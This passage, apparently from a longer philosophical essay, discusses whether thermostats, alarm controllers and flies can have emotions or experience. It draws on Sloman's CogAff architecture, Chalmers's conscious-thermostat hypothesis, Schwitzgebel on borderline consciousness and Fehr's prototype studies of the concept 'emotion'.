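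A system can have desire-like states without wanting anything in the ordinary sense. Sloman wrote in 2001 that the AI systems of the time did not really want to do things or care whether they succeeded, even when programmers had given them the appearance of caring. He thought that to want and care as animals do, a system would need types of architecture that nobody had yet analysed.

### Alarms and layers

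Emotion is narrower than affect. On the general definition that Sloman and colleagues give in the 2005 chapter, an organism is in an emotional state when it meets two conditions:

- some part of it, which has the biological function of noticing abnormal states and responding to them, has noticed such a state;
- that part is interrupting or modulating other processes, or is disposed to do so.

An alarm mechanism is useful to an animal because careful thought is slow. An antelope choosing a route to a waterhole has to stop choosing when a lion appears, and has no time to reason about the lion. In Sloman's account, the alarm mechanism receives signals from all the main parts of the system and can quickly redirect any of them. It has to rely on pattern recognition to be fast, so it sometimes makes mistakes, though it may improve with training.

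The phrase "disposed to do so" covers emotions that are not currently disrupting anything. A man grieving for his wife may work all morning without thinking about her, then find a letter in her handwriting and be unable to continue. Sloman treats long-term emotions such as grief and jealousy as largely dispositional. They emerge when something acts as a reminder or when other demands on attention ease.

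The emotions a system can have depend on what else it contains. Sloman and his collaborators describe the possible architectures with a scheme called CogAff, named after their Cognition and Affect project. It divides a system into perception, central processing and action, and each of these into three layers, making nine boxes. An alarm mechanism may connect to all nine. An organism or machine may lack some of the boxes or connect them differently. H-CogAff is the version they conjecture for adult humans.

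| Layer | What it does | Emotions it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive | Responds automatically to conditions inside or outside the system | Primary, such as being startled or frozen with terror |
| Deliberative | Considers what might happen and makes plans | Secondary, such as apprehension and relief |
| Self-monitoring, which Sloman calls meta-management | Observes, evaluates and partly redirects the system's own processes | Tertiary, such as humiliation, infatuation and grief |

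The layers run at the same time, and none is in complete control. The reactive layer probably evolved first, and some animals may have nothing else. Earlier writers, including the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, had distinguished primary from secondary emotions, and Sloman added the tertiary class.

A primary emotion such as being startled needs only the reactive layer, perhaps with an alarm system. A secondary emotion can begin with a thought, as when a hiker becomes apprehensive by imagining a bridge giving way, although nothing she sees or hears has changed. Relief also requires being able to represent what might have happened. If flies have only a reactive layer, as Sloman suspects of insects, a fly that escapes a swatter cannot be relieved.

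Tertiary emotions involve a partial loss of control over one's own attention. For example, an infatuated student keeps thinking about one person while trying to revise for an exam. A system that could never direct its attention cannot lose control of it, so it cannot be infatuated, however agitated its behaviour looks.

Sloman regards the three classes as a rough beginning. They do not distinguish a flash of anger from jealousy that gradually affects a person's whole life. Emotions that share a name can also differ greatly. Sloman points out that when wildebeest stampede towards a human and a rabbit, the human's fear can have complexities that the rabbit's cannot. An automatic escape reaction and a decision to escape may look the same from outside.

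### The four test cases

A simple thermostat does not meet Sloman's definition. Its only process is regulating the temperature, and turning the heating on is part of that process, not an interruption of it. A cold room is also normal for a device whose purpose is to deal with cold rooms. This is a better reply to the trivialisation argument than insisting that thermostats have no emotions, because Sloman's definition, unlike premise 1, requires other processes that the state disrupts or could disrupt.

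For the rate-sensing thermostat, the answer depends on its design. In the proportional-plus-derivative version, one formula sets the heater's power, and no separate part detects slow warming. But an engineer could produce exactly the same power with a basic loop that sets it from the error alone and a separate supervisor that measures the rate of warming and adjusts the loop's output. The supervisor would be modulating a process that would otherwise continue unchanged.

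Slow warming would also have to count as abnormal. A supervisor that makes an adjustment every minute is regulating normally, while one that acts only when somebody has left a window open is closer to an alarm. The general definition sets no threshold for how unusual a state must be, so some versions of the device remain borderline.

Sloman and colleagues count the fly as a limiting case of emotion. Something in it detects the approaching swatter, and the fly stops feeding and starts to escape. They doubt that single-celled organisms qualify. One reason for doubt is that a cell swimming away from a harmful chemical may have no alarm separate from the mechanisms that steer it the rest of the time.

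The alarm controller closely matches the functional part of the definition. When one part detects that the flame has gone out, the controller shuts the gas valve, reads its sensors more often and ignores the household's timer, none of which it would otherwise have done. It is in some ways a clearer case than the fly, since its circuit diagram shows which part interrupts which.

### Do artefacts qualify too cheaply?

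Taken literally, the definition excludes the controller because it refers to organisms and biological functions, but Sloman and colleagues cannot easily rely on that wording. They define function by the needs that something serves and the counterfactuals that hold, without reference to evolution or any other history. They illustrate alarms with a watchdog that monitors writing to a computer's disk. They also expect suitably complex robots to have human-like emotions, so on their view being an organism would not be essential.

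Suppose we replace "organism" with "system" and drop "biological". A household circuit breaker detects an abnormally large current and cuts off the lights and the cooker. It serves a need of the wiring, which might otherwise overheat, and it would do so for many different faults. A tripped breaker therefore seems to put the wiring into an emotional state, so the trivialisation argument about thermostats applies to circuit breakers too.

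The definition could exclude the breaker by requiring the interrupted processes to be information processes that belong to the same system, as planning a route and feeding belong to the same animal. A breaker stops a flow of electricity that was not controlling anything for the wiring. This condition fits Sloman's interest in information-processing architectures, but it does not exclude the alarm controller, which interrupts its own regulation of the temperature.

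Requiring the alarm to serve the system's own needs does not exclude the controller either. If gas keeps flowing after the flame goes out, it may explode and destroy the boiler, so shutting the valve protects the heating system as well as the household. The controller therefore meets this requirement better than the simple thermostat, which serves only the people who want to be warm.

If the definition excludes the controller, the most likely reason is that the controller has too few activities to interrupt. A fly may be feeding, walking, cleaning itself or courting when the swatter arrives, and its escape has to interrupt whichever it is doing. The controller has one main activity and one fixed response to trouble. But this is only a difference in the number of processes, and the definition doesn't imply a particular minimum.

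Sloman's account admits some simple artefacts, at least as limiting cases of primary emotion. He can accept this more easily than most people because, on his view, it means only that the controller has a part that detects faults and interrupts other processes. The controller cannot be apprehensive, because it cannot consider what might happen, and it cannot be humiliated. Expecting more from the word "emotion" here means applying concepts that belong to a different architecture.

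### Why the design stance is enough

Sloman does not assume that a system is rational, which the intentional stance requires. He argues that most reactive mechanisms are neither rational nor irrational, because "they simply react". He adds that any complex design has side effects, some of them harmful, and that a system can have the equivalent of software bugs without physical damage. He cites addiction and self-harming behaviour as evidence that people have such bugs.

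On this view, the frightened man who turns back at the departure gate had made a plan in his deliberative layer, and an alarm interrupted it. We can describe his retreat without finding a set of desires that makes it reasonable.

Sloman's design stance covers virtual machines as well as visible hardware. Virtual machines are made of software parts, and examples include chess programs and word processors. Events in a chess program have real causes and effects, even though "checkmate" is not a term of physics and the same program could run on very different computers. Sloman compares such events to poverty, which can cause theft although it is not a physical phenomenon. On his view, emotions are states of virtual machines that run on brains or other hardware.

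Sloman also holds that a certain virtual machine exists when a suitable computer is switched on and working, and that this is not just an arbitrary interpretation of what the hardware is doing. He therefore means his claims about emotion to be true or false of the system, not relative to a stance as Dennett's claims about belief are.

If emotions are defined by architecture, behaviour cannot settle whether a system has them. Much of what happens in a virtual machine never affects outward behaviour, and Sloman accepts that infinitely many architectures, some too tangled for anyone to understand, could produce any given lifetime of behaviour. For animals, he proposes to narrow the choice by asking which architectures could have evolved, which could run on known biological mechanisms and which fit the effects of brain damage. Most of this work is unnecessary for household controllers because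 their designers know how they are put together, so Sloman's question is much easier to answer for the alarm controller than for the fly.

What counts as a function may still depend partly on the observer's point of view, because functions serve needs and a need is always a condition for some outcome. The controller's hour without heating serves the need for safety but not the need for warmth, so an observer who cared only about warmth might call the shutdown a malfunction. Survival and reproduction are obvious outcomes to choose for an animal, but the choice for a machine usually reflects what its owner wants from it.

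### One word for many mechanisms

If different architectures support different emotions, then a startled fly, an apprehensive hiker and a grieving widower may have little in common except the word "emotion". *An "everything but" framework for modeling emotion* (2004), from the same symposium as Sloman's 2004 paper, goes further by denying that the concept has any role in explaining or simulating behaviour, though it accepts that emotion exists as experience.

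Sloman agrees that the everyday concept of emotion is too confused for scientific use, but he wants to refine it, as chemistry refined everyday concepts of matter. People could recognise iron, carbon and water long before they knew about atoms. When scientists discovered how matter is put together, they kept those words, made them more precise, and added categories nobody had thought of, such as isotopes. Sloman hopes that a theory of mental architectures will do the same for "emotion". He imagines a much more complicated counterpart of the periodic table, which scientists could test partly by how many distinct kinds of fear it accounts for.

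Sloman thinks researchers can start looking for the mechanisms of emotion before they have a perfect definition of it, and that insisting on the definition first gets the order wrong. Physicists define force, mass and acceleration largely by their relations to one another within a theory, and those definitions change when the theory does.

But Sloman also notes that the comparison with chemistry is only partial, because all matter has one architecture whereas minds have many. This difference seems to weaken the comparison more than he allows. It makes sense to call two samples iron because they contain the same kind of atom, wherever they come from. Nothing comparable guarantees that fear in a fly and fear in a human have a common ingredient. Humans may have inherited some startle mechanisms from ancestors they share with other animals, but an alarm controller has no such ancestors.

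All these cases do share the pattern in the general definition, in which a part detects something abnormal and disrupts other processes. That pattern is abstract enough to cover a startle, years of grief, and also the controller. We could exclude the controller by requiring, for example, a particular kind of brain circuit, but then some tertiary emotions might no longer belong with the primary ones. It is hard to see how an architectural definition could include everything we call emotion and still exclude every simple machine. Sloman would probably not mind, since he considers it pointless to ask which definition is correct.

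### Component or by-product?

Sloman's architecture has no separate component for emotion. In the 2005 chapter, Sloman and colleagues expect the more human-like robot emotions to emerge from the interaction of many mechanisms that serve other purposes. Alvarado, Adams and Burbeck, three researchers at IBM, admired much of his architecture but thought it was a mistake to omit such a component. In *The Role of Emotion in an Architecture of Mind* (2002), they argue that a mind needs a mechanism whose function is to produce emotional states, because those states coordinate its different layers, guide learning and help it respond flexibly to new situations.

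Damasio described patients with frontal lobe damage who lost certain emotions and could no longer manage their lives well, and he concluded that intelligence requires emotion. Sloman replies that the patients may have lost a mechanism for controlling attention that supported both their emotions and their judgement. He compares this to an operating system that runs many programs at once and can begin "thrashing", which means that it spends more time moving data in and out of memory than doing useful work. Damage that limited the system to one program at a time would stop the thrashing and remove much of the system's usefulness, but this would not show that a good operating system needs a thrashing mechanism.

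The reply shows that Damasio's conclusion does not follow from those cases alone. But Alvarado and colleagues also cite experiments in which psychologists changed people's emotional states and found effects on memory, perception and attention. Positive affect in particular helps people learn and solve problems, and Alvarado's group argues that neither alarms nor conflicts over resources explain this well. This is a fair criticism of defining emotion by interruption, since that definition fits panic better than cheerfulness. Sloman could classify cheerfulness as a mood, and so as affect but not emotion, but he would still need to explain why it helps people learn and solve problems.

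They also argue that without a general emotional mechanism, a designer would have to foresee each conflict between processes and specify the system's response. They prefer a single coordinating function, which different parts of a brain or computer may carry out in different ways.

They are less convincing when they attribute to Sloman the view that emotion has no direct causal role in controlling behaviour because it is a by-product. Thrashing is also a by-product, and it slows a computer down. In Sloman's definition, an emotional state involves interrupting other processes or a disposition to interrupt them, so it can affect what a system does. He denies only that a system needs a special component to produce such states.

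The two alarm controllers have identical logs, while one has a single timer and the other has three. Sloman's general definition treats them alike, because in both a part has detected a fault and normal operation has stopped as a result. But only the single timer looks like the coordinating mechanism that Alvarado and colleagues have in mind.

Even the single timer would probably not satisfy them, because the controller's alarm lacks two features they consider important in an emotional mechanism. The first is arousal, which can rise and fall and which determines how far an emotion's influence extends. The second is that the same event should not always produce the same response. They planned to build both features into Joshua Blue, a project to simulate a mind that learns from experience much as a child does.

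## Chalmers on minimal experience in a thermostat

McCarthy, Dennett and Sloman ascribe mental states to a system based on what it does or how its parts work together. Even if their accounts fully explained why the alarm controller keeps the gas off for an hour, we could still ask whether being in that state feels like anything. David Chalmers thinks that for every system, including the human brain, this question is separate from how it works. In 1996 he asked what it is like to be a thermostat, and argued that we should take seriously the possibility that it is like something.

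### What a state does and what it is like

Chalmers divides mental properties into two kinds. Psychological properties help to cause or explain behaviour. Phenomenal properties concern what it is like to be in a state, such as how red looks or how a toothache hurts. He calls a system conscious if it has phenomenal properties, so a system can be conscious in this sense without being self-aware.

Chalmers tests whether a word mainly refers to a psychological or a phenomenal property by asking whether it could apply without any particular feeling. Learning is psychological, because a system learns if its abilities adapt to new circumstances, whatever it feels. Sensation is mainly phenomenal. Pain is both, since the word covers the unpleasant feeling and also the state that injury causes and that leads to avoidance. Chalmers sees little point in arguing about which is real pain, and suggests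 the terms "psychological pain" and "phenomenal pain". People confuse the two because they usually occur together.

Emotions also have both aspects. Thinking of sadness brings a distinct kind of experience to mind, but sadness also has typical causes and effects. Chalmers leaves open whether an emotion has to be felt. A functional definition of emotion, such as the one in the trivialisation argument, covers only the psychological aspect.

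Chalmers argues that explaining what a state does never explains why it feels like something. He therefore treats experience as a fundamental feature of nature, as physicists treat mass and charge, and looks for laws that connect it to physical processes. He calls this position naturalistic dualism. One law he considers may imply that thermostats are conscious.

### Information with two aspects

Chalmers's proposed law concerns information. He holds that a physical object carries information when differences between its possible states affect something else. A compact disc with a scratch too small for the player to detect is in the same information state as a perfect copy. But a disc missing one of the tiny pits that the player reads is in a different information state, because the output changes.

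Experience has a similar structure. Colours vary in hue, saturation and intensity, so each colour we experience has a place in a three-dimensional space. The visual system also analyses light along three dimensions, and every experienced difference in colour corresponds to a difference in processing. Chalmers suggests that the same information has a physical aspect in the brain and a phenomenal aspect in experience. In stating this double-aspect principle, he claims only that at least some physical information has a phenomenal aspect, so the information in a thermostat is certain to have one only if all information does.

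One of Chalmers's arguments for the principle starts from what people say about their experiences. The part of the brain that reports seeing red has access only to a position in the space of colours, not to the wavelengths of the light or the neurons that processed it. A person asked how red differs from green can therefore say little more than that they are different. We should expect a system with such limited access to talk about simple, indescribable qualities. Chalmers reasons that if information states explain why we say we are conscious, they may also be the basis of our being conscious.

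This argument gives little support to the claim that a thermostat has experience. A thermostat makes no judgements about experience, so there are no such judgements to explain. People who extend the principle to thermostats do so because a law covering all information would be simpler than a law covering only some.

### Three states without structure

Chalmers's thermostat has three information states, one that leads to heating, one to cooling and one to no action. If all information has a phenomenal aspect, each of these states comes with a different experience.

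Chalmers first compares the thermostat's three experiences to seeing only black, only white and only grey, but then says that even this is far too rich, because a visual field has dimensions and these colours have relatively rich natures of their own. The thermostat's experiences would differ from one another but have no further structure. Nothing in our own experience would resemble them, so we could not imagine them any better than a blind person can imagine sight.

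Chalmers speaks of an unarticulated "flash" of experience, without concepts or thought. He denies that a thermostat is intelligent or self-conscious. Strictly speaking, he would also rather not say that the device has experiences. We say that a person, not a brain, has experiences, and he thinks that experiences are associated with a thermostat in a similarly indirect way.

### The case for a conscious thermostat

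Chalmers offers several considerations in favour of minimal experience in a thermostat, but no proof. One begins with humans and moves to simpler and simpler systems. Few people doubt that dogs are conscious, and mice perceive their surroundings much as we do, though with less complexity. A mouse's experience plausibly contains every distinction that its visual system can make and use. Similar reasoning applies to lizards, fish and slugs.

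Chalmers thinks that if experience stops somewhere on this scale, it must either vanish suddenly or fade faster than perception. He finds it unlikely that experience would vanish suddenly from animals that still perceive a good deal. If it faded faster than perception, some animals would have fairly rich perception and much poorer experience, which he finds strange. If perception and experience instead become simpler together, the simplest experience should occur in a system with the simplest perception. A thermostat seems a natural candidate because it makes one or two distinctions and acts on them.

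But a gap between perception and experience may be less strange than Chalmers suggests. When people walk, their brains use detailed information to keep them balanced, and they experience very little of it. If so much processing can happen in us without experience, perhaps it can in a whole animal. Chalmers answers that this information may come with experiences that belong to a different subject inside the same brain. That answer assumes that all information has a phenomenal aspect, which is what the argument was supposed to make plausible.

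Any threshold for consciousness also looks arbitrary. It would be odd if a system with *n* elements were not conscious and a system with *n* + 1 elements were. Baldness has no such threshold, because some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not. Chalmers doubts that consciousness can be indeterminate in this way. If he is wrong, the argument fails, because consciousness could then fade out without a threshold.

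Chalmers also argues that if experience is a fundamental property, it should be widespread, like mass and charge, which occur in simple things throughout the universe. He would find it surprising if experience appeared only late in the universe's history and only in a few complex systems, although he admits that this involves no contradiction. The argument gives no reason to change their minds to people who think consciousness is a biological process like digestion, since they would not expect such a process to occur in something as simple as an electron.

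Finally, he challenges anyone who finds the idea crazy to say what a thermostat lacks that is obviously necessary for experience. His *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"* examines some candidates. Lloyd had used NETtalk, an artificial neural network that picks up distinctions in English phonetics, as a model of consciousness. Chalmers asks why Lloyd stopped at NETtalk, since a thermostat also takes an input, transforms it and produces an output. NETtalk can superimpose several pieces of information in the same units, but Chalmers thinks a two-unit network, which he calls a "superthermostat", could do the same. He also doubts that experience requires this ability, since a creature so badly damaged that it could feel only hot and cold would still feel something.

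Consciousness cannot require the ability to report experiences if dogs and cats are conscious. Requiring the ability to think about one's own experiences also seems too demanding, since a dog might see a ball without reflecting on seeing it. Complexity, which some people suggest as a requirement, matters only for what it makes possible. Living things need it to adapt and reproduce, but nobody has identified a comparable function that consciousness depends on. To Chalmers, the essential feature of human colour vision seems to be that the brain makes distinctions and uses them to control behaviour, which very simple systems can also do.

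Dennett also looked for a missing factor and, having found none, was ready to give up sentience as a special category, whereas Chalmers concludes that experience may extend much further than we thought. The failure to find an ingredient is weak evidence for either conclusion, because scientists have proposed several and have not settled which is right. *Borderline consciousness* (Eric Schwitzgebel, 2023) lists theories that require, for example, that information be available to many processes across the brain, or that an animal be capable of certain kinds of learning. A simple thermostat meets neither requirement, because it has only one process and does not learn.

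Chalmers calls it only "just possible" that there is something it is like to be a thermostat. In his commentary, he mainly criticises the use of such systems as models of experience. Lloyd conceded that the network NETtalk models experience without having any. Chalmers finds this harder to believe than that NETtalk is conscious. He argues that a model should explain what it models, and nothing in the network explains why its processing should come with experience. Making the network more complicated would not help, because it would only add processing.

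Some people object that we can understand a thermostat completely without mentioning consciousness. Chalmers thinks the same would be true of a brain once we understood its processing. The fact that we build thermostats without deliberately adding consciousness doesn't set them apart from brains, since parents don't deliberately add it to a child's brain either.

### Chalmers's reservations

Chalmers is much more confident of naturalistic dualism than of the view that experience is everywhere. He allows that a thermostat might have only "protoexperience", a simpler, nonexperiential property that can make up experience when suitably combined. This would keep the continuity between thermostats and people without implying that thermostats literally feel anything. But it introduces a class of properties that nobody understands.

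Chalmers also considers restricting the double-aspect principle to certain kinds of information. Perhaps information has a phenomenal aspect only when something amplifies it so that it has large later effects. A thermostat would meet this condition, since a slight movement of a metal strip can start a boiler. Perhaps only active causal processes count, in which case a thermostat might feel nothing while it stays in one state. Or perhaps the information must be available for controlling the whole system, although Chalmers thinks this condition is too vague for a fundamental law. He guesses that some restriction exists but that thermostats may satisfy it.

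### Overlapping systems, rocks and information

One reason to restrict the principle is that it otherwise implies too many experiences. We can usually divide a system's causes and effects in several slightly different ways, and each gives a different set of information states. In the simple thermostat, the sensor can turn the heating on, turn it off or leave it as it is, so it has three information states in relation to the switch. But the switch has only two in relation to the heater. Taken literally, the principle implies that one device has two sets of experiences.

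The same is true of the brain, where Chalmers might share his head with several near-copies of himself, which he finds harder to accept than conscious thermostats. Compact disc players and stomachs also process a lot of information, but they worry him less. They lack the coherent organisation of a mind, so he expects any experience that accompanies them to be nothing like ours.

Rocks present a similar difficulty because they too have information states, expanding when they warm and contracting when they cool. Chalmers would say that a rock may contain conscious systems, rather than that it is conscious, much as his office contains his experiences without having any itself. He thinks a thermostat is different because we pick it out as an information-processing device, so one set of states is the obvious one to associate with it.

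This reply specifies which objects to call conscious, but it does not reduce the amount of experience in the world. If a warming rock contains the same kind of causal differences as a thermostat's metal strip, the principle implies that both have the same kind of experience, however we classify them. For Chalmers, then, experience itself is not stance-relative, although our choice of which object to credit with it may be.

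Romain Brette, in *Notes on consciousness. (VIII) Is a thermostat conscious?*, objects to putting brains and thermostats on one scale of information processing. Chalmers uses the mathematician Claude Shannon's concept of information, which comes from the theory of communication. Brette argues that this kind of information exists only for an outside observer who can compare a signal with what it is about. He concludes that a thermostat cannot be conscious of temperature, because we could replace its temperature sensor with a different sensor, or even a random number generator, and the rest of the device would work exactly as before.

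Chalmers can accept that conclusion, because his hypothesis requires only that the thermostat have three different experiences, not that it be conscious of temperature. He also defines a physical information state by its effects, not by what an observer could learn from it. A reader of Brette's post similarly points out that an electric current in the visual part of the brain can make someone see a flash when there is no light, and the person is still having an experience.

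Brette's other argument comes from the television series *Bewitched*, in which Samantha can freeze everyone around her. They notice nothing when they unfreeze, and Brette thinks it is clear that they experienced nothing while frozen. He concludes that anything in a fixed state, such as a thermostat registering "cold", has no experience, because time has stopped for it. If experience requires change, a thermostat cannot have a continuous experience of cold, but it could still have an experience each time it switches. Chalmers leaves open whether experience requires activity. Brette also doesn't settle whether the thermostat and the room together have an experience.

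### Why three bare states are not an emotion

If Chalmers's hypothesis is true, the thermostat has three experiences, but nothing in his description makes any of them good or bad for it. Even in people, the same sensation can have different valence at different times, as when a cold drink is welcome on a hot afternoon but unwelcome after a walk in the snow. Brette imagines a tiny scientist inside a thermostat who can observe only a signal with two values. The scientist might notice how often the signal switched, but couldn't tell from it that one value was worse than the other.

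Even if a generous functional definition of emotion put the thermostat in psychological distress at 18 °C, and the thermostat had an experience at that moment, the experience would not necessarily be one of distress. Chalmers explains that we identify kinds of experience by the psychological states they usually accompany, so "the feeling of happiness" means the sort of experience that tends to accompany happiness. To count as a feeling of distress, the thermostat's experience would have to be the same sort of experience as human distress, but Chalmers expects it to resemble nothing in human experience.

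Chalmers also says that emotions pervade and colour all our other experiences while they last. A thermostat in one bare state has no other experiences to colour. He thinks that self-consciousness, intelligence and thought almost certainly need a more complex system than a thermostat, because they have large psychological components. He does not list emotion with them, but he thinks it has a strong psychological component too, so the same reasoning may apply, at least to emotions that involve planning or self-evaluation. The reasoning is less convincing for simple alarm, because a fairly simple circuit, such as the alarm controller, can interrupt other processes.

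We would need a further law to get from experience to valence. It would have to specify which states feel good or bad, how strongly, and whether they are good or bad for the thermostat or only for the people who want to be warm. The double-aspect principle cannot do this, because it connects patterns of similarity and difference. If three unstructured experiences swapped places, so that a pleasant one became unpleasant, the pattern would be the same. Chalmers similarly accepts that we can imagine someone whose experiences of red and green are reversed while all the relations between colours stay the same.

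The principle might be more informative about intensity. Chalmers suggests that a more intense emotion has a greater effect on later processing, and the rate-sensing thermostat can vary its output. But slow progress and simple cold can produce the same output. With D set to half an hour, as before, the thermostat gives the same power when the room is 1 °C too cold and warming by 0.5 °C an hour as when the room is 0.75 °C too cold and not warming at all. In relation to the heater, these are a single information state. If the thermostat has an experience, it is the same in both cases, so it can't be a distinct feeling of frustration at slow progress.

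One possible law, similar to those in some control theories of valence, is that a state feels bad if it triggers activity that tends to end it. Both "too hot" and "too cold" would then be unpleasant. But bright light makes our pupils narrow, which lets in less light, and we usually don't find this unpleasant. A defender could say that the mechanism controlling the pupil has an unpleasant experience of its own, which we do not share. That is consistent with Chalmers's view of unconscious processing, but then no human report could count against the law.

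Lee (2025) argues in *Consciousness Makes Things Matter* that being conscious is what makes something capable of being better or worse off. If Lee is right, an experience without valence might still matter morally.

### Can it be indeterminate whether something is conscious?

Chalmers's argument about thresholds assumes that every system is either definitely conscious or definitely not. The blog post *The Negative Semantic Argument* defends this assumption by arguing that, although someone can be only partly awake, being partly awake definitely feels like something.

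Schwitzgebel thinks consciousness has borderline cases. He considers four possibilities: nothing is conscious, everything is conscious, there is a sharp line between conscious and non-conscious systems, or some systems fall in between. He sets aside the first two as highly counterintuitive and argues mainly against a sharp line. Most scientific theories connect consciousness with something that comes in degrees, such as how widely information spreads through the brain. If a tiny increase in that spread caused a large jump in consciousness, we would expect memory, attention and behaviour to jump as well. We see no such jump when infants develop or when we compare different animals. If consciousness jumped and nothing else changed, consciousness would seem to have almost no effects.

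A defender of the sharp line between having experience and having none could say that the first step across it is very small. Schwitzgebel calls this the "Luminous Penny" view, because having one penny is definitely different from having no money, although it buys almost nothing. We can imagine a visual field that shrinks to a grey dot and then disappears, but it is hard to think of an animal that would have only the dot. Lizards see a great deal, so their visual experience, if they have any, should be fairly detailed. Ants and snails also seem to sense too much. Schwitzgebel says that this reasoning leads Chalmers down to the thermostat. Schwitzgebel himself rejects the sharp line, so he doesn't need to find something that has only the smallest amount of experience.

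Most people find borderline consciousness impossible to imagine, since half an experience already seems to be an experience. Schwitzgebel replies that trying to imagine what a borderline state is like guarantees failure, because there isn't anything it is definitely like. He compares this to looking for borderline bald people through a filter that shows only people who are definitely bald. Michael Antony and Jonathan Simon argue that a concept can be vague only if we can describe its borderline cases. Schwitzgebel answers that our understanding of consciousness may be incomplete, just as people in 1500 could use the words "gold" and "alive" successfully without understanding the boundaries of either.

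This answer seems right, but Schwitzgebel's positive case depends on a broadly naturalistic view, in which graded physical or functional processes give rise to consciousness. Chalmers thinks it can be indeterminate whether a man is bald because baldness depends on more basic facts about his hair. If experience is fundamental, it has no more basic facts to depend on. Whether consciousness can have borderline cases therefore depends partly on whether experience is fundamental, which is the larger dispute between Chalmers and the naturalists. Chalmers's idea of protoexperience would bring the two sides closer because, as he notes, experience might appear gradually if it is made from protoexperience and only protoexperience is fundamental.

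In a later essay, *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)*, Schwitzgebel suggests that consciousness may seem all-or-nothing because of how human brains work. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once, and in humans this may usually happen completely or not at all. A machine with a different design might make information available to only some of its processes, and so be neither definitely conscious nor definitely nonconscious.

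Vagueness also affects another argument that supports the possibility of experience in a thermostat. Chalmers holds that a system's experience does not depend on what it is made of, so being made of metal would not disqualify a thermostat. In one thought experiment supporting this view, silicon chips replace a person's neurons one at a time. It would be strange if the person's experience faded while they kept insisting it was as vivid as ever. Mogensen (2024), in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, shows how to resist this argument by assuming, among other things, that consciousness has vague boundaries.

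A property can come in degrees without having borderline cases of this kind. Any amount of water might make a towel wet, yet one towel can be wetter than another. Lee and Mankowitz (2026), in *The Gradability of 'Conscious'*, argue that "conscious" sometimes works like this, so we can sensibly call one creature more conscious than another. On this view, if thermostats had minimal experiences, they would be conscious in the full sense of the word, but less conscious than mice.

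Whether consciousness comes in degrees depends on more than how people use the word. Lee (2023) argues in *Degrees of Consciousness* that it depends on which theory of consciousness is true, and that most theories imply that consciousness does come in degrees. The answer also depends on what we are measuring. Lee's essay *The Light & the Room* distinguishes whether something has experience at all from what that experience is like. A mouse's experience might contain far more than a thermostat's, even if both had experience in exactly the same sense.

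None of this shows that thermostats feel anything. If Schwitzgebel is right, the borderline cases might be jellyfish or lizards. Either way, consciousness could fade out gradually among animals, and a thermostat could be so far below them that it definitely has no experience.

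## What it means for emotion to come in degrees

The argument over borderline consciousness was about whether experience stops at a sharp line or fades out. The same question applies to emotion, but "emotion comes in degrees" can also mean other things. Someone who calls a fly "a bit" afraid may mean that its fear is mild, that its state is simple, or that she isn't sure it is afraid. These claims need different evidence, and people easily confuse an argument for one with an argument for another.

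### Five meanings of "degree"

At least five meanings matter for thermostats:

- intensity, or how strong a state is, from slight unease to terror;
- richness, or how many distinctions a state can register and how many effects it has;
- typicality, or how good an example of emotion people take a state to be;
- indeterminacy, where no fact settles whether the word applies;
- confidence, or how sure an observer is that the word applies.

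Intensity (how strong a state is) and richness (how many effects it has) can occur separately in heating controllers. The rate-sensing thermostat raises its output a little when the room warms slightly too slowly, and a lot when the room barely warms at all, so its state varies in strength but has only one effect. The alarm controller's state has four effects, including shutting the gas valve and overriding the timer, but it doesn't vary in strength because every fault produces the same hour-long response.

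Intensity also differs from typicality. A starving man's hunger is intense, yet hunger is a doubtful example of an emotion. Rust (2026), in *Emotions, Moods, and Affective States*, lists it with tiredness and pain among the edge cases that some researchers count as affect but not as emotion. Slight annoyance is a much better example, though it is much weaker. A poor example of a category also need not be a borderline case, since a penguin is a poor example of a bird but is definitely one.

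Confidence and indeterminacy are the easiest to confuse. Suppose a householder wakes up in a cold house and finds the gas off. The controller may be in its alarm state, or the timer may have turned the heating off for the night. She might give each explanation even odds, although the controller is entirely in one state or the other and its circuit board would show which. Her odds are a matter of confidence, as are the bits that a hidden alarm state saves and Orseau and colleagues' even odds that a thermostat is an agent. Sloman's doubt about the fly is a case of indeterminacy. It would remain even with a complete map of the fly's nervous system, because the meaning of "afraid" is not precise enough to settle it.

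Researchers usually measure the intensity of people's emotions by asking them. Rust gives the example of rating how upset you are from 1 to 5, and notes that bodily signs such as skin responses often don't match what people report. By contrast, we can measure the strength of the rate-sensing thermostat's state exactly, but this doesn't establish that it is the strength of an emotion.

### Typicality and the everyday word

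According to prototype theory, people organise many everyday concepts around their best examples instead of a strict definition. Eleanor Rosch and her associates found this pattern for categories such as fruit, furniture and vehicles. In the 1982 master's thesis *Prototype categorization of emotion*, Fehr later used six studies to test whether "emotion" works the same way.

When Fehr asked people to list emotions, they tended to begin with happiness, anger and sadness, and they named these more often than respect, awe or boredom. When they were next asked for types of each emotion, they had no ready words, invented phrases and agreed very little. Fehr then asked people how good an example of emotion each of 20 words from the first study was. They found the question meaningful and agreed in their ratings.

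The remaining studies tested whether typicality affected other tasks. People were quicker to confirm that a highly typical state is an emotion. When asked to name a word's general category, they answered "emotion" more often for typical states. They also listed the attributes of each state, and typical emotions shared more attributes with the rest of the group. Fehr concluded that people can use the word "emotion" in an orderly way without being able to define it. In 1984, Fehr and the psychologist James Russell published seven studies in which they argued that membership in the concept is a matter of degree and has no sharp boundary.

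The studies are good evidence about how people use the word "emotion" but weaker evidence about what emotions are, because people give graded ratings even when a category has a sharp boundary. In 1983 Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman found that people rate 3 as a better example of an odd number than 447, though both are equally odd. Ratings of how typical fear and respect are as emotions could likewise vary by degree even if a precise theory counted both as emotions, or only one.

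The ratings might also differ in other languages. Tappolet (2025), in *Foundations of Emotion*, mentions the Japanese *amae*, a pleasurable feeling of dependency, and the Russian *toska*, a mixture of melancholy and yearning. People who grow up with such words may have different ideas of a central example of emotion, but the internal states of a fly or a boiler would be the same. Tappolet suggests a more modest use for typical cases, in which theorists start from emotions that nearly everyone accepts, such as fear, anger and disgust, and see whether a single theory explains them all.

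Fehr's 20 words all named states that people have, so her ratings can be used to compare fear with respect, but not a person's fear with a controller's alarm. If people rated the controller's alarm on the same scale, they would presumably put it near the bottom. But something with a low rating could be an emotion, a borderline case or not an emotion at all. A bat, for example, has wings and flies like most birds, but is not a bird to any degree.

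### Richness and the building blocks of emotion

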